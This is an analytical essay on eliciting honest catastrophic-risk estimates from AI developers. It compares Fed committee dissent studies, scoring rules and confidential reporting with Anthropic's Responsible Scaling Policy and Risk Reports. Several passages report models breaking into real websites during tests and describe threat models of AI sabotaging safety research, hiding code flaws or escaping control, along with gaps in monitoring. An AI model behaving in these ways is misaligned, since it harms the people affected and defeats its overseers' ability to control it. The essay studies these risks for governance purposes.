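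Warsh submitted no projection, because he has long argued that such forecasts commit policymakers to a path. He encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting theirs, and the Federal Reserve (2026) was still publishing participants' projections in September. People may therefore be reluctant to report even an estimate that decides nothing if the public treats it as a promise. The projections also don't show how each participant's rate forecast depends on their forecasts for jobs and inflation. Similarly, if developers published only a percentage, readers couldn't see the reasoning behind it.

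#### Voicing disagreement and voting for the decision

Transcripts are better evidence of whether members say what they think before they comply. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) coded the views members expressed in meetings from 1989 to 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chair. Voting members disagreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time in discussion, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Meade originally reported much higher disagreement in discussion, 28% for voters and 34% for non-voters, but later corrected these figures.

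The corrected figure for non-voters is 19.3%, well above the figure for voters. But non-voters are always regional presidents, who disagree with the chair more often than governors do, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people speak more freely when they don't have to vote.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) found a wider gap over a longer period. In 347 Fed meetings between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations voiced in discussion differed from the final decision, compared with 7% dissent in formal votes. Meade cites a study that found a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, when justices disagreed in 40% of private conference votes but only 9% of official decisions.

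Meade suggests reasons why a member might object and then vote in favour. The disagreement may be too small to justify a formal dissent, or the member may worry that many dissents would weaken the institution. Members may also speak up to influence a later decision. Each reason would give an AI developer grounds to report its own estimate even after it had agreed to comply.

#### When the transcripts became public

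Until October 1993, most members believed that the Fed erased the tapes of its meetings once staff had written the minutes. They then learned that staff had kept transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts, and it later decided to publish those of new meetings after five years. Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected publication.

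Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used this change to test whether publicity discourages dissent. They found that members became less likely to disagree with the chair's proposals. In an earlier version (2004), they report an effect on views about both the current interest rate and the direction of future policy. The table shows the counts that Swank and colleagues compiled from Meade's data for voting members, excluding 1993. Each period had 32 meetings.

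| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions voiced | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreements voiced | 48 | 27 |
| Disagreed, then voted for the chair's proposed rate | 27 | 16 |
| Formal dissents | 35 | 13 |

Voiced disagreement fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%. But among members who voiced disagreement, the share who still voted for the proposal hardly changed, at 56% before and 59% after. This suggests that publicity may discourage developers from reporting honestly more than it discourages them from complying.

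Some of the disagreement may have moved out of the recorded meetings. Swank and colleagues argue that members who had to debate on the record would settle their differences beforehand, as Greenspan had predicted. Governors, who worked in the same building as the chair and could easily meet in advance, voiced 71% fewer disagreements after the change, while regional presidents voiced 29% fewer. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, also described a real exchange of ideas at a board meeting the day before the committee met. If developers had to publish their estimates, they might likewise agree on a figure in private first, and readers would mistake it for five independent judgments.

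Hansen and colleagues studied how members talked as well as how often they disagreed. They focused on the 19 members who were serving when the policy changed and used a topic model, a program that sorts text into themes by finding words that tend to occur together. In the part of the meeting where members debated interest rates, the average member used 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, so the discussions became more like a series of prepared speeches.

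The economy also changed, so a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The researchers therefore compared members with different amounts of experience at the Fed, reasoning that newer members had more to gain from impressing outsiders. In the interest-rate debate, a member with 20 years less experience cut their statements by an additional 34% of the earlier average, and their questions by 52%. The model's estimate of their probability of expressing no dissent rose by 3.5%. When the researchers instead used Meade and Stasavage's direct coding of dissent, the difference between newer and more experienced members was not statistically significant, which weakens the evidence for conformity.

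Publicity also seems to have made newer members work harder. In the discussion of the economy, which members prepared for in advance, the newer ones cited 48% more numbers, relative to experienced colleagues, and covered a wider range of topics. The topics they discussed also became better predictors of what others, including Greenspan, would discuss later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the harm of conformity. But influence on a conversation is only an indirect measure of useful information, since colleagues can also take up a mistaken idea.

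Iaryczower and colleagues estimated how often members would recommend the right policy with and without publicity, using a model that separates members' information, policy preferences and concern for reputation. Publicity led to more mistakes in booms but fewer in recessions, and it improved recommendations overall. This was mainly because members suppressed their policy biases to appear competent and impartial. Less disagreement can therefore mean that people are hiding their biases rather than their evidence, although this result depends on the model being right about what each member knew and wanted.

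#### How AI developers differ

AI developers have stronger reasons to misreport than Fed policymakers, who work for one institution with the same legal goals and don't gain customers when a colleague's proposal fails. Developers also give up more when they comply, because a developer could release its system alone, while no Fed policymaker can set interest rates alone. According to *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), policy has followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's. Rival companies would be unlikely to accept a leader with that much influence.

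The committee also gets more feedback than developers do. It meets about eight times a year, sees what happens to prices and jobs, and can reverse a mistake. Developers may never learn whether a 2% estimate of the chance of catastrophe was better than a 20% one, and they may be unable to undo a release that goes wrong. The Fed's record is therefore good evidence that people can disagree openly and still act together, but weak evidence that competing companies would do so about catastrophic risks.

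### Rewarding accurate estimates

Developers could agree to pay for accuracy. A proper scoring rule sets the payments so that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting exactly what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance that its system will cause a serious security incident within a year. If it reports 20%, its expected penalty is

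0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

The developer expects a penalty of 0.17 if it reports 10% and 0.19 if it reports 2%. The difference must be squared for honest reporting to be the best choice. If the penalty were the plain difference, the developer would expect 0.32 for reporting 20% but only 0.2 for reporting zero, so it would do best to report zero.

The incentive to report honestly is weak for rare events. Under the Brier score, misreporting raises the expected penalty by the square of the gap between the developer's report and its actual belief. With $1 million at stake, a developer that believes 20% and reports 10% loses $10,000 on average. One that believes 1% and reports 0.1% loses only $81 on average, although it has understated the risk by a factor of ten. Neither amount would matter much to a company that expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from a release.

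A logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, penalizes the second developer more heavily. On the same scale, the developer's expected loss is about $14,000. But in 99 cases out of 100 it would end up about $9,000 ahead of an honest forecaster, and in the remaining case it would lose an extra $2.3 million. Managers who expected to have left before such a loss might well accept that gamble.

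Scoring fails completely if the event would prevent anyone from paying. A developer can ignore the penalty for missing a catastrophe that ends civilisation, because nobody would be left to collect it. Payments take place only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so a forecast of zero scores best whatever the developer believes.

A similar problem arises when a forecast prevents the event it concerns. If a developer reports a 40% chance that a system would cause a disaster and the group withholds the system, nobody finds out whether 40% was too high. A developer that exaggerates the risk enough to stop the release therefore avoids the penalty for exaggerating. The group could restore the incentive to report honestly by occasionally releasing a withheld system at random, but that would be reckless if the system might be catastrophic.

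Scoring rules are more useful for frequent, survivable events, such as another team bypassing a system's safeguards within a month. Over time, a group could learn which developers were well calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. The group would still have to assume that skill at predicting small failures carries over to catastrophes.

In 2021, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed paying forecasters for predicting what another well-informed group will forecast. Forecasters can then be paid without waiting for the event, but a developer with unusual evidence might report the conventional figure because it expects the other group to report it.

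### Looking for surprisingly popular answers

Even honest reports can mislead if most developers lack the crucial evidence. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that can find the right answer when the majority is wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

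One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect many others to say yes. "No" therefore receives more votes than predicted, even if it doesn't win a majority. In tests on subjects ranging from state capitals to skin lesions, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

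To apply this to AI systems, suppose that 30% of them have a certain flaw. Each assessor's test detects it in 40% of flawed systems and gives a false alarm in 10% of sound ones. An assessor whose test raises an alarm should put the chance of a flaw at 63%, answer "flawed", and predict that 29% of assessors will answer "flawed". One whose test finds nothing should put the chance at 22%, answer "sound", and predict that 17% will answer "flawed". With many assessors, the results would be as follows.

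| | If the system is flawed | If the system is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer "flawed" | 40% | 10% |
| Average prediction of that share | 22% | 18% |
| Majority's answer | Sound | Sound |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Flawed | Sound |

The majority misses every flaw because most tests do, while the surprisingly popular answer is right in both cases. But the method needs a large group. With five assessors, a single "flawed" answer makes up 20% of the total, just above the average prediction of 19%, so one false alarm is enough to reject a sound system. This would happen to 41% of sound systems. With 100 assessors, the method would reject only about 0.2% of them and almost never miss a flaw. There aren't 100 frontier developers, but the existing ones could ask their safety researchers individually. Researchers who rely on the same tests would still share errors.

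The method also doesn't stop people from lying. In a group of five whose tests all found nothing, one developer could answer "flawed" and predict that nobody else would. Its answer would then be surprisingly popular, and it could block the release alone. In 2004, Prelec described a related payment scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards people for answers that are more common than predicted. Under certain assumptions, each person does best by answering honestly if the others do. For developers, however, the reward would have to outweigh their interest in the release decision.

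### Reporting in confidence

Developers could instead send their estimates to a trusted third party that publishes only the pooled result. If outsiders can't see which developer reported 20%, that developer has less reason to move towards its rivals' figures to protect its reputation. Confidentiality would also reduce the legal and commercial costs of admitting to a serious risk. The third party could examine test results that would be dangerous to publish, and ask a developer with an unusual estimate to explain it. Individual figures would stay private, whereas sealing the first estimates hides them only until everyone has submitted one.

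With only five developers, the pooled result could still reveal one developer's estimate. If four developers have a published mean of 2.5% and the mean rises to 6% when a fifth joins, anyone can work out that the fifth reported 20%. A median would reveal less and be harder to manipulate. Resistance to manipulation matters because confidentiality does not reduce the motive to exaggerate. A developer can tell a trusted official that a rival's system is dangerous just as easily as it can tell the public, and with less risk of embarrassment if it is wrong.

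The public would also lose the dissenter's warning. Everyone would depend on the third party's competence, and outsiders couldn't check its work. Developers might also prepare less carefully, if the evidence from newer Fed members applies to them.

Publishing the individual reports after a delay would be a reasonable compromise. By then much of the commercial information would be out of date, but each developer would still know that others would eventually compare its estimate with its evidence. However, the Fed's five-year delay did not remove the pressure to conform, and a warning about a catastrophe would be of little use five years late. The third party would therefore need the power to alert governments immediately. Developers would also have to consider that confidentiality might not last. Until Congress began asking questions, the Fed's policymakers thought no lasting record of their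 debates existed.

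## What AI companies' published risk estimates show

The Fed's policymakers in effect publish estimates to one another and then vote. AI companies have no such process, and the nearest real test of separating the judgment of risk from the decision about how to act is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since February 2026, the policy has allowed Anthropic to keep pace with its competitors even if it considers the risk high, but it must then acknowledge that risk publicly.

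### How Anthropic's policy works

Before 2026, Anthropic had committed to keep the absolute risk of its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, most recently in July with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

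Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do alone next to what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. Once AI can do the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to argue strongly that even well-resourced states and its own chief executive couldn't steal or misuse its models. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse its AI development, test its models' alignment and publish what it finds, but it does not promise to reach the level of safety it recommends.

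Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of threat, the company assesses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It has also promised to say when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk other developers' systems already pose. Without that promise, five companies could each truthfully report a small marginal risk while none reported the total.

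If Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is small, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the report. But Anthropic's managers make the assessment that triggers this requirement. If they rate the absolute risk as low, they don't need an argument about marginal risk or the extra approval, which gives them some reason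 to prefer a low rating.

### Following rivals forward

Under the proposal to defer in action, an optimistic developer in a unilateralist situation usually holds back to reduce the risk, because the others think a system is dangerous. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, is mainly about a worried developer that goes ahead because the others will, which may add to the risk. In both cases, the developer acts against its own estimate.

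| | Deferring in action while reporting one's own estimate | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The group, by a rule that everyone accepted in advance | Anthropic, with board and trust approval in some cases |
| Usual effect on a developer that disagrees | An optimistic developer holds back | A worried developer may go ahead |
| What the developer reports | Its own estimate, before it learns the others' | Its assessment of absolute risk, with no requirement to make it before seeing competitors' |
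| What happens to the estimates | The group pools them | Readers can compare them, but no rule combines them |

The last row shows that the policy wouldn't require developers to stop even if all five thought the risk was unacceptable. A vote would stop them all, but if they all had policies like Anthropic's, each could publish a warning and go ahead. Governments would at least know that the developers agreed about the danger, but a government would have to step in to stop them.

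An appendix to the policy does commit Anthropic to follow its competitors' caution in some circumstances:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can.
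- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar or lower cost, it will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither commitment to delay applies if even one close competitor has weak safeguards, which is probably the most likely case. If Anthropic had four close rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all four could do so would be only 41% (0.8⁴). Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they could. In all other cases, the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves the decision to its discretion.

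In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, point out that the policy also changed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to plan strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not have similar ones. It now plans weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The starting point matters most when companies can't see one another's safeguards clearly. Two companies in that position would both keep their strong safeguards if they followed the old rule. Under the new rule, each would wait for evidence about the other, so neither would strengthen its safeguards, even if both would have preferred to do so together.

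### Whether the old commitment discouraged honesty

Anthropic had implied that it would pause if it could not introduce the required safeguards before a model crossed a capability threshold. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that this gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he had felt that pressure himself. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he thought it would be easier to be honest in a document whose conclusions did not automatically force the company to stop.

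In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If so, the company would have had to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model was below the threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it adopted a rewritten policy without that threshold.

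The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite abandoned many of Anthropic's commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors were less careful, but Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the commitment was more binding than it was.

They also think a pause would have been a believable signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. They expect that a report that calls the risk unacceptably high but still justifies a release "will not trigger the same reaction". Outsiders have more reason to believe a pause than a published warning, because a pause costs the company revenue and a warning costs it little.

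Despite this, Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite fairly favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If the company had kept the commitment and then used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer a company that admits its limits, but they worry that others will copy the weaker commitments without the additional transparency. That concern is reasonable, because eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first one.

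#### Thresholds that move

The new policy has reduced the pressure on Anthropic's thresholds but not removed it. The threshold for automated AI research still determines which models count as highly capable, and therefore when the commitments to delay apply. It also determines when Anthropic must have an outside reviewer assess a Risk Report whose public version omits important information.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by nine, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

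Anthropic clarified in July that the threshold concerns the overall pace of progress. If AI tools doubled the speed of progress but other obstacles halved it, the pace would be unchanged and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. That makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but researchers could come to depend heavily on AI without triggering an outside review.

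In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer would change the threshold or find a way around it. Mowshowitz also expects them to act if a model was obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold. If that is right, the outcome would depend on the companies' judgment at the time, which outsiders can check only if the companies explain it honestly.

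### What Anthropic has reported so far

Anthropic has changed its ratings of the risk from misaligned AI only once. Misaligned AI here means a model that acts in ways its developer and users would not want, for example by sabotaging safety research.

| Published | Models covered | Rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
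| February 2026 | Models covered by the first Risk Report under the new policy | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low |
| August 2026 | Models in use on 15 July, including an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| After August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The October 2025 report (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run, and Anthropic published it with an internal review and an independent review by METR. In April, Anthropic examined six main ways Mythos Preview could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by hiding weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models or by escaping the company's control. The August report listed eight, adding sabotage at other AI developers and interference in major governments' decisions.

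#### What moved the August rating

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests. The company decided not to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best released models, but it did not slow development broadly.

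Anthropic still thought its detailed arguments probably supported a rating of "very low", but it raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain of those arguments. It gave the same reason when it later rated Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This was sensible, because a company that has just discovered serious behaviour it had missed should trust its other safety arguments less, even if the behaviour does not directly contradict them.

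According to Mowshowitz, the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and broke into real websites in three incidents, about one for every 47,000 runs. Someone reading 50 random runs a week would come across such an incident about once every 18 years. Developers therefore need automated monitors to find rare failures, and those monitors may miss them too.

A disclosure by its rival OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own test records for similar failures. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Both companies had missed the same kind of failure, so their earlier confidence should have counted for less than two independent judgments.

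#### The February rating that Anthropic revised

The August report also shows that an honest estimate can be wrong because a company doesn't know what is happening in its own systems. For 11 months, Anthropic processed 133 million exchanges with contractors without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

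Anthropic had not noticed this when it published its February report. It has since raised that report's rating for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The company did not have to publish such an embarrassing correction so prominently, which is some evidence of its candor. But the correction also means that readers can't rely on a sincere rating unless somebody has checked the facts behind it.

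According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of Anthropic's four risk ratings had worsened since February, but none was above "low". The rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", although Anthropic was less sure of it because its models had reached the top of its best tests. On a newer test, in which models try to find the causes of past technical problems at Anthropic, Model 2 solved 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85% could fully replace its research staff.

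#### How much the arguments depend on one assumption

Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment into problems it knows about, unknown problems that would appear in many situations, and unknown problems that would appear only in particular ones. For each of these, it considers

probability × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

and the total risk is the sum. Mowshowitz accepts this as a definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts, and notes that there is no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium".

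Much of the argument also relies on the claim that current models are bad at acting covertly. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose a company has five safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the models can deceive all five, the chance that all five fail is at least 5%. A shared error can therefore affect several arguments in one company's report, just as it can affect several developers.

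#### What outsiders made of it

Mowshowitz was grateful for the August report and thought it revealed much that Anthropic did not have to disclose, including an occasion when unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources without any monitoring. But he found the safety arguments weaker than he had expected, and would be inclined to rate the risk as "medium" rather than "low". Anthropic disclosed enough evidence for readers to reach a different conclusion, which they could not have done from its rating alone.

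Formal outside review has been more limited. Since April, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, but it did not request one in August. A METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. METR later tested Fable 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic's rating for automated AI research. The August report also includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which raised at least one of the same concerns as Mowshowitz. That review is useful, but it is a poor substitute for one by an independent reviewer.

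Anthropic's ratings are words rather than numbers, so other developers could not put them into a mean or a median. One company's "low" might mean a chance of one in a thousand and another's one in fifty. Even rough numerical ranges would make it easier to compare companies and to see how much a rating had changed.

### Whether any company has admitted a high risk and gone ahead

Anthropic has never published a rating above "low" for these risks, so its promise to acknowledge a high absolute risk has not been tested in the hardest case. A company risks little by being candid about moderately bad news. It would show that it can report honestly when doing so makes its own decision look dangerous only if it called the risk high and still went ahead. No leading developer appears to have done this.

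OpenAI has come closest, since it released models under the name Astra after publicly classifying Astra's cyber capabilities as critical, the company's most serious category. But the classification describes what the model can do before safeguards, and OpenAI did not say that the risk remaining after safeguards was high.

OpenAI's promise to announce when it lowers safeguards because of a competitor is also narrower than Anthropic's promise, which applies to the level of risk, whatever caused it. OpenAI's clause would not require an announcement if its models became much more dangerous while its safeguards stayed the same. However, outsiders may find it easier to tell whether a company has removed a safeguard than whether it privately considers the risk significant.

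According to Williams and Freund, no other leading company regularly published an overall risk assessment of this kind when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Readers therefore can't yet tell whether several developers would independently reach similar conclusions. If others start publishing such assessments after reading Anthropic's, they may copy its list of threats and its ratings.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

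California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also send, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Williams and Freund think the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what these quarterly summaries should contain.

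The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exemption, a company could be fined for every mistaken estimate and would say as little as possible. The exemption would probably cover an error like Anthropic's February rating if the company had taken reasonable care to check its filters.

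A prosecutor could use records to disprove a factual claim, such as that a filter was working. A rating would be much harder to disprove, because records can't show that a risk a company called "low" was really "medium". The law is therefore likely to improve the evidence in companies' reports more than the conclusions they draw from it.

Official ratings can also differ because they use different definitions of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's own policy uses "catastrophic risk" for much worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic could therefore truthfully call the risk low in a Risk Report and higher in a document for California.

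The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, requires developers to send the AI Office a detailed report on each of their most advanced models. They may go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. As with Anthropic's old commitment, a developer that admits to an unacceptable risk has to stop, which gives it a reason to understate the risk. But here the AI Office can examine the report and challenge a rating that looks too low. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request.

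### What candour can cost

In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity. If courts accept such warnings as evidence, lawyers will probably advise companies to publish fewer of them.

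Silence would only partly protect a company, though. The nonprofits sued five companies together, and plaintiffs could still cite rivals' warnings about the same technology against a company that said nothing. If a company privately thought the risk was high but publicly called it low, its internal documents might later harm it more than an honest report would have. Courts could make honesty safer by treating a published warning as less serious than a concealed one, but companies can't be sure they will.

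Candour can also bring political trouble. In its letter, the Office of Rep. Casar bases much of its criticism on facts that Anthropic had disclosed, and notes that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Public scrutiny should work this way, but other companies may conclude that disclosure leads to harder questions.

#### Investors

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, which gives it more to lose from publishing a high risk estimate. Such an estimate could lower the value of its shares, including those its employees hold, and make it harder to raise money. But US securities law makes companies liable for materially misleading statements in their offering documents, so hiding a serious risk from investors could also be costly.

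The company's ownership structure offers some protection. According to Fortune, the trust elects a majority of the board, and a single share held through the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore couldn't vote to replace the managers over a frank Risk Report. The trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, so they are better placed than most directors to approve a report that could lower its price. It is unclear whether they would challenge the managers, and they have not yet had to vote on a decision that relied on marginal risk.

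#### Competition law

Competition law is a bigger obstacle to joint decisions than to honest reports, because a developer that publishes its own estimate is acting alone. If five competitors agreed not to release a system whenever their pooled risk estimate was too high, they would be agreeing to limit what they sell. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

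A safety motive would not necessarily protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. AI developers could argue that their case is different because they would be evaluating particular dangers rather than banning price competition in general, but a company's lawyers might still advise against joining the arrangement. A government could reduce the legal risk by supervising the arrangement or imposing the limit itself.

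The law thus makes Anthropic's approach easier than the full proposal. A company can publish an estimate and make its own decision without its competitors' agreement. It is harder for companies to decide jointly, based on their estimates, to hold back.

### What employees fear

In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, a much bleaker view than the official ratings gave. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

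These fears do not show that Anthropic's published ratings were dishonest, because the two concern different models and different questions. The August rating covers models in use by 15 July, under the restrictions and monitoring that applied to them, and the November rating covers Mythos 5.2. The employees were worried about what might happen if the public could use the strongest models that were still unreleased at the end of November. A model could pose a low risk while a few teams use it under close supervision and still be too dangerous to release.

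Mills's report also can't show how common the fears are. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. A single official rating can also hide disagreement. In its August report, Anthropic admitted that it had no consensus on how likely serious harm from automated research was.

Anthropic could measure this disagreement fairly easily. The July version of its policy requires it to share the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees. It could ask each of them for a private estimate before they learned the official rating, and publish the results without names, as the Fed does with its policymakers' projections. If most employees chose a higher rating than the company did, readers would know to ask the company to explain the difference.

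The policy should also produce some evidence about the newer models fairly soon. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses a significantly greater risk of serious misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Either way, its next full Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.
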